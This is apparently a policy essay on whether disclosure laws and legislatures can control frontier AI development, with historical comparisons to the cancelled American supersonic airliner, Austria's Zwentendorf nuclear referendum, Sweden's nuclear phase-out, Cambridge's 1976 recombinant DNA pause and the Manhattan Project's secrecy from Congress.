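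The administration has also drawn up a framework for reviewing frontier models before their wider release. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that the administration shared an outline with a handful of technology companies but did not publish the details. Civil-society groups have asked for the terms, and the non-profit Protect Democracy has sued to get them. Legislators have struggled to pass controls of this kind. But voters cannot tell whether officials are using the review, or using it well, if they do not know what it covers.

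Anthropic went furthest in practice by delaying its next model. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had put off the main training run by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It would hold back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in capabilities research. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

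No American law could have required this delay. It applied before training, when SB 1047's first duties would have begun and when SB 53 has almost no effect. But Anthropic chose the length, continued its smaller-scale research and can end the delay at any time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. One reason to expect such a small effect is that a pause by one company does not bind its competitors, which is the usual argument for a law.

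The announcement also shows how quickly a company can change its view of its obligations. Less than two weeks earlier, Hashim and colleagues had quoted a New York Times article about employees who asked whether Anthropic should pause training better models. Amodei had rejected the idea and told staff that the company could pace itself without harming itself. He may have had good reasons for deciding on a modest delay, but the public had no way to force that decision and cannot make him extend the delay.

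### Whether disclosure is enough

The best argument for disclosure laws starts from how little legislators know about which rules AI needs. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's, in which legislators who act early may choose the wrong rules, but waiting may leave people exposed. A disclosure law lets them act at once and learn what to do next. AEI also calls compulsory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Neither position is simply a defence of the industry, although one of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a first step, and want better evaluation, fuller reports on serious incidents and a response to recursive self-improvement.

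Disclosure changes some behaviour too. A company that has to publish its safety framework cannot weaken it without critics noticing. Employees who report a serious danger have legal protection they lacked before. An official who has received reports for a year will understand the companies better than one who first deals with them in an emergency.

Critics answer that these laws leave the important decisions with the companies. Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who advised on California's November report, said that the staff cafeteria at a frontier developer gets more oversight than its models. Becerra said that companies "do not get to grade their own safety", but under SB 53 they mostly do. A company decides which risks are acceptable, runs or commissions the tests, and judges whether the results allow a release. If it publishes an honest report that a model is dangerous, but its framework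 permits the release, the law gives officials no way to stop the release.

The events of 2026 support parts of both arguments. Evidence about real failures led to stronger proposals, as the supporters of disclosure had predicted. Within months of the summer's incidents, Newsom reversed his position and members of both parties in Congress proposed emergency powers. But the most important evidence came from OpenAI's own disclosure of the Hugging Face incident, not from the state's incident reporting system. SB 53's definition of a reportable incident would probably not have required that disclosure. A disclosure law that misses such incidents has not had a fair test as a source of evidence, and legislators could fix the definition fairly easily.

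Calling disclosure a first step also assumes that a legislature can later pass stricter rules. California could start with reports in 2025 and consider shutdown orders in 2027 because Congress had not preempted its laws in between. A federal law that preempted the states and required only disclosure would prevent them from adding stricter controls. Only Congress could then do so, and it has not yet passed a frontier AI law.

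## Earlier technologies that voters or legislatures stopped

Legislatures and voters have sometimes stopped or restricted a technology before it did the harm people feared. Congress ended a project to build an American supersonic airliner in 1971, before the plane flew. Austrians voted in 1978 not to switch on a finished nuclear power station, and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, paused some genetic engineering experiments in 1976 and then regulated them. But Congress paid for the atomic bomb when only a few of its members knew what the money was for, and Sweden never completed the nuclear phase-out that followed its 1980 referendum.

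### The American supersonic airliner

In June 1963 President Kennedy committed the government to helping industry build an airliner that flew faster than sound. Britain and France were already developing Concorde, and Pan American had just taken options on six. According to Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast*, Kennedy told Congress that the government's share would never exceed $750 million. He also named three dangers that could justify changing or ending the project: technical problems that engineers could not solve, poor economics, and too much public disturbance from sonic booms, the thunder-like noises that people on the ground hear when an aircraft passes faster than sound.

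*The Supersonic Transport* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) recounts that by 1969 the supersonic airliner's planned weight had grown from 350,000 pounds to 750,000, and its expected sonic boom had grown too. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) supervised the project but also wanted it to succeed, and when Boeing missed a target, the agency set an easier one. California's SB 53 similarly lets AI developers rewrite their own safety frameworks.

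Evidence about sonic booms was unusually good because military jets already made them. In 1964 the FAA subjected the 300,000 residents of Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months. More than 15,000 people filed complaints, and only 73 per cent of those polled thought they could learn to live with the noise. Politicians therefore had years to consider the harm before a supersonic airliner caused it.

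For a long time this made little difference. President Nixon commissioned two reviews in 1969, and both came out strongly against the project. He went ahead anyway and tried to keep the reviews confidential. Representative Henry Reuss forced the release of one of them, but Congress still approved the money that year by about the same wide margins as before. After that, votes in Congress shifted quickly against the project.

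| Date | Chamber | For the project | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1970 | House | 176 | 172 |
| December 1970 | Senate | 41 | 52 |
| 18 March 1971 | House | 204 | 215 |
| 24 March 1971 | Senate | 46 | 51 |
| 19 May 1971, attempt at revival | Senate | 37 | 58 |

Primack and von Hippel give much of the credit for stopping the American supersonic airliner to William Shurcliff, who ran the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in his spare time. He sent newspapers maps of the areas the booms would hit. Environmental groups then made the airliner an issue in the 1970 congressional elections. Richard Garwin, who had led one of Nixon's reviews of the project, testified that a single take-off would be as loud as 50 jumbo jets taking off at once. But in the end, most members of Congress who turned against the project did so because they thought it was a poor use of money.

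On 24 March, the Senate voted on whether to spend $134 million on two prototypes of the supersonic transport, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *1971 Scorecard Vote* (1971). Nixon, in *Statement About House Approval of Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program*, had promised not to allow production until all environmental concerns were satisfied. Congress therefore stopped the aircraft during development, when the president was asking only to learn more about it. Time's *How the SST Died* reports that Nixon telephoned one wavering senator and wrote to another that he would keep open a naval shipyard on her state's border. Senator Clinton Anderson had voted for the aircraft before but switched sides because, he said, his mail had run heavily against it.

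An aide to Warren Magnuson, one of the project's main sponsors in the Senate, said afterwards that trading favours works on smaller issues but fails once the whole country is watching. This is close to Culpepper's distinction between quiet and noisy politics. It also suggests that the damaging documents released in 1969 had little effect because few voters were paying attention yet.

The airliner's opponents had an advantage that critics of AI companies lack. The airliner needed new public money every year, so either chamber could end it by firmly refusing to pay, and a president cannot veto a refusal to spend. Private AI developers can continue unless Congress passes a law to stop them, so a divided Congress, which was enough to end the airliner, does not stop frontier AI development.

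Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only British Airways and Air France flew it regularly. Najeeb Halaby, who had promoted the American supersonic airliner as head of the FAA, later said it would have been "a financial disaster for all concerned". Congress's cancellation of the project put about 13,000 people out of work, although one congressman complained that Boeing and General Electric seemed to welcome it. The decision looks wise in hindsight, but it is a weaker precedent for stopping a product that makes money. AI companies already have many paying customers and investors eager to fund the next model.

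In 1973 the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over land because nobody could then reliably control the sonic boom. Pilots can now fly in ways that keep the boom from reaching the ground, so FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) proposes to replace the ban with a limit on the pressure that reaches the ground. Congress was considering a bill on the subject as of August 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). The 1973 rule restricted speed because speed was easy to measure, although the FAA's real concern was noise, and the FAA took 53 years to propose this correction. Computing thresholds for AI also restrict what is easy to measure instead of the real concern, and correcting them should not take that long.

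### Two nuclear referendums

Austria's parliament had unanimously supported building a nuclear power station, and a group of Austrian electricity companies began work at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, in April 1972. The plant cost about 5.2 billion schillings, or roughly €1.4 billion in today's money. In 1976 the government started a campaign to explain the benefits and safety of nuclear power, but the campaign provoked a public argument, and large demonstrations followed in 1977.

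On 5 November 1978, Austrians voted on a law that would have allowed the completed nuclear plant at Zwentendorf to start operating. They rejected it by 1,606,777 votes to 1,576,709, or 50.5 per cent to 49.5. The result would have been reversed if about 15,000 of those who voted no had voted yes. Parliament banned nuclear power the following month, and the plant has never produced nuclear electricity.

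Zwentendorf does not fit the Collingridge dilemma well, because voters stopped the plant after the companies had spent nearly all the money. But nobody relied on its electricity yet. Dependence may be a bigger obstacle to control than sunk costs. If so, a legislature would find it easier to block an unreleased AI model, however expensive, than to withdraw one that hospitals and banks already use.

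Even a vote on a single question can get mixed up with other issues. Austria's Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he would resign if he lost the referendum, which probably persuaded some of his opponents to vote against the nuclear plant. He lost but stayed in office, and six months later his party won an absolute majority in parliament. Austrians who liked the government but not its reactor could express both opinions, which is the benefit Besley and Coate claim for separate votes.

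Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power on 23 March 1980, a year after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The country already had six reactors running and six more finished or under construction. Voters chose between three options, all of which involved eventually giving up nuclear power.

- Option 1, with 18.9 per cent, would have let all twelve reactors run before a gradual phase-out.
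- Option 2, with 39.1 per cent, was similar but added more public ownership.
- Option 3, with 38.7 per cent, would have stopped the expansion and closed the six running reactors within ten years.

Sweden's 1980 referendum on nuclear power was advisory, and its result was open to interpretation because no option won a majority and voters who wanted to keep nuclear power permanently had no option to choose. Parliament set 2010 as the end date, but Sweden then brought six more reactors into service, more than doubling its nuclear capacity. By 2009 it had closed only two reactors, and that February the governing parties agreed to allow replacements. Six reactors still supply about 30 per cent of the country's electricity.

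Austrians decided about one nuclear plant, and the decision took effect at once. Sweden's promise had a deadline 30 years away, and the governing parties abandoned it after eight more general elections. Those later governments were elected too and had good reasons to reconsider, including climate change, so the reversal was not simply a failure of democracy. Still, a parliament cannot bind its successors, and as the deadline approached, Swedish homes and industry had relied on reactors for decades. A legislature that let AI companies expand now in exchange for strict limits in the 2030s would take the same risk, with a technology that changes much faster.

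### Genetic engineering in Cambridge

Recombinant DNA research joins genes from different organisms, often inside bacteria. In 1974, some biologists who feared that altered bacteria might escape and cause disease asked colleagues to pause certain experiments. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued safety guidelines that sorted experiments by the precautions they needed, from P1 for the least dangerous to P4 for the most.

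Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, with controlled access and air pressure that kept microbes in. After two crowded hearings, the Cambridge city council voted 5–4 on 7 July 1976 for a three-month "good faith" pause on P3 and P4 experiments, and later extended it by three months. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), written by a group of critics, objected that the pause spared supposedly safer work at Harvard and MIT. If the NIH had misjudged the risks, that work could be more dangerous than the paused experiments, because it had almost no physical barriers.

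The council also created a review board of local residents. The city manager rejected a board that included committed supporters and opponents because he expected antagonism between them (City of Cambridge, 1976). The residents chosen included a nurse who was a nun, a physician and a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company. Cambridge Day reports that none had experience in biological research, and that they met twice a week for four months and heard both sides much as a jury would. In December they unanimously recommended letting the research continue under rules stricter than the federal ones.

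The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) passed on 7 February by nine votes to none. Even the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, voted for it after his proposal for a complete ban had failed, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*. The ordinance did several things that American laws on frontier AI do not:

- A city committee had to review every proposed project and could visit laboratories.
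- P3 experiments had to use bacteria that scientists had weakened so that they were unlikely to survive outside.
- The city banned any experiment that the NIH considered more hazardous than that.
- The health commissioner could close a laboratory that broke the rules.

The fine was only $200 a day, which Harvard could afford, so the power to close laboratories mattered much more. The NIH guidelines bound only institutions that took federal money, whereas the ordinance covered all such research in the city, including any by private companies. This is the clearest example in this section of controlling work inside a laboratory in advance.

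Cambridge did not stop the technology for long. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* reports that the council kept the rules in 1981, when companies were arriving, and that one councillor argued private industry could not be left to regulate itself. The committee survives under a new name, and Cambridge has become one of the world's leading centres for biotechnology. The early rules evidently did not drive the industry away, although being near Harvard and MIT gave companies a strong reason to put up with them. The feared epidemics never came, and nobody can tell whether the ordinance prevented any.

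The review board also had the help of federal guidelines, which were based on scientists' ranking of the experiments by risk. The residents could decide whether those guidelines were strict enough instead of writing their own. A citizens' panel on AI would lack that help. It would find much less agreement among experts about which models are dangerous, and the companies hold much of the evidence.

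### The atomic bomb

President Roosevelt approved full-scale work on the atomic bomb in December 1942, and the Manhattan Project eventually cost more than $2 billion. At first officials paid for it with money that Congress had voted for other purposes. In 1944 they asked congressional leaders for $800 million and hid it in the military budget as "expediting production". In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the journalist Catie Edmondson says that only seven or eight legislators knew what the money was for. She found no real debate about the bill's contents in either chamber's record. Bernstein (2024), in *How Not to Do History by the New York Times*, criticises her newspaper article for presenting this as a little-known secret, but an official memo from the time supports the main point.

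*Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945) describes how the War Department handled questions from members of Congress about the Manhattan Project. By February 1945 the project employed 120,000 people and had spent $1.2 billion. Officials told a House subcommittee the total but declined to answer several other questions, and the subcommittee did not object. The department had already refused to let a Senate committee led by Harry Truman visit the project's site in Washington state.

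Representative Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the military spending subcommittee, was harder to put off. He threatened to demand an investigation unless he learned more. Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, recommended showing him a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being". Engel could have used the breakdown to check whether the army was overpaying for houses, but he could not have learned from it that the army was building a bomb. Legislators could be in a similar position if AI companies send them long reports that leave out what matters most.

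The atomic bomb was a government project at every stage, so Congress could have stopped it by withholding money. That power was of little use because most members did not know what they were funding until August 1945, after the United States had destroyed Hiroshima. Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission the following year.

Secrecy on this scale did not prevent leaks from the atomic bomb project. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* takes its count of leak investigations from the project's official history. Members of Congress were kept uninformed partly because their own leaders agreed to this during the war. By contrast, leaders of Congress today have no such agreement with AI companies, and any member can discuss AI in public.

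### Where frontier AI fits

| Case | Who paid | Visible site | Secrecy | Foreign competition | Ease of moving elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic airliner | Mostly taxpayers | Airports and flight paths | Officials withheld reports | Strong in appearance | Low, because it needed US public money |
| Zwentendorf | Austrian electricity companies | One plant | Low | Low | None for the plant |
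| Cambridge DNA research | Mostly public grants | University laboratories | Low | Mainly other laboratories | High |
| Atomic bomb | Taxpayers | Huge sites with a hidden purpose | Extreme | Fear of a German bomb | Low |
| Swedish reactors | Public and private companies | Several plants | Low | Low | None for the plants |
| Frontier AI | Mostly private investors | Data centres, but not models | High inside companies | Strong | High for models, lower for data centres |

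Frontier AI differs most from the airliner in its funding, for the reason already given. Only its data centres closely resemble the Zwentendorf reactor, which is why the 2026 ballot measures could stop them. Much of a reactor's danger is local, so a vote on the site is also a vote on that danger, whereas a model can do harm thousands of miles from the computers that trained it. Austria faced a milder form of this problem in 1986, when fallout from Chernobyl reached it despite its ban on nuclear power.

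AI development is much more like the atomic bomb project in its secrecy than it first appears. Nobody could hide an industry whose products more than a billion people use, but companies can still keep unreleased models out of sight. Congressional committees are better placed to investigate than Engel was, as long as a majority is willing to issue subpoenas.

In the 1960s, supporters of the supersonic airliner made nearly the same argument about foreign rivals that is now made about AI. They warned that the country would lose jobs, exports and prestige if Europe got ahead. Congress stopped the project anyway, and one of Nixon's panels had already found that the foreign threat was not materialising. The Manhattan Project began partly from fear of a German bomb, but Germany was not close to building one. Legislators therefore have good reason to ask for evidence when a company says it cannot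 slow down because of China. These examples do not show that the Chinese threat is also exaggerated, however. China already has capable developers, and an AI lead could matter for military power in a way that a faster airliner did not.

Cambridge best shows what happens when people can move. Lydia Villa-Komaroff, a biologist at Harvard, moved her experiments to a laboratory in New York state during the pause and returned when it ended. An AI company could similarly use computers in another state, and copying a finished model is easier than moving a laboratory. California has more leverage than Cambridge did because it can set conditions for selling a model to its residents, wherever the company trained it. It has less leverage over models that a company keeps for its own use.

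### The problem with famous cases

Five well-known cases cannot show how often representative institutions succeed. People remember Zwentendorf because it is unusual for a country to build a nuclear plant and never use it. They are less likely to remember a technology that worried people but never came to a vote. In 1974, France decided on a huge expansion of nuclear power without a vote in parliament, which is probably closer to how countries usually make such decisions.

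Some less famous votes had mixed or non-binding results. In September 1990 the Swiss rejected a nuclear phase-out but approved a halt to new plants. Lithuanians voted by 65 per cent to 35 against a new nuclear plant in 2012, but the vote was only advisory. A fair study would list all the technologies that caused serious public alarm in a given period, count how many reached a vote, and record what happened afterwards. It would also have to include technologies that people restricted needlessly, because a legislature that stopped everything would show that it could control technology but not that it had good judgement.

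Five cases are too few to separate the effects of five conditions. The supersonic airliner offers somewhat better evidence, because Congress voted on it repeatedly. Between the autumn of 1969 and the spring of 1971, the project's dependence on public money, its builder (Boeing) and its rival (Concorde) stayed the same. The economy and the federal budget worsened, which probably cost the project some votes. The other large change was that voters started to pay attention. The same Senate that had easily approved the money in 1969 refused it a year later.
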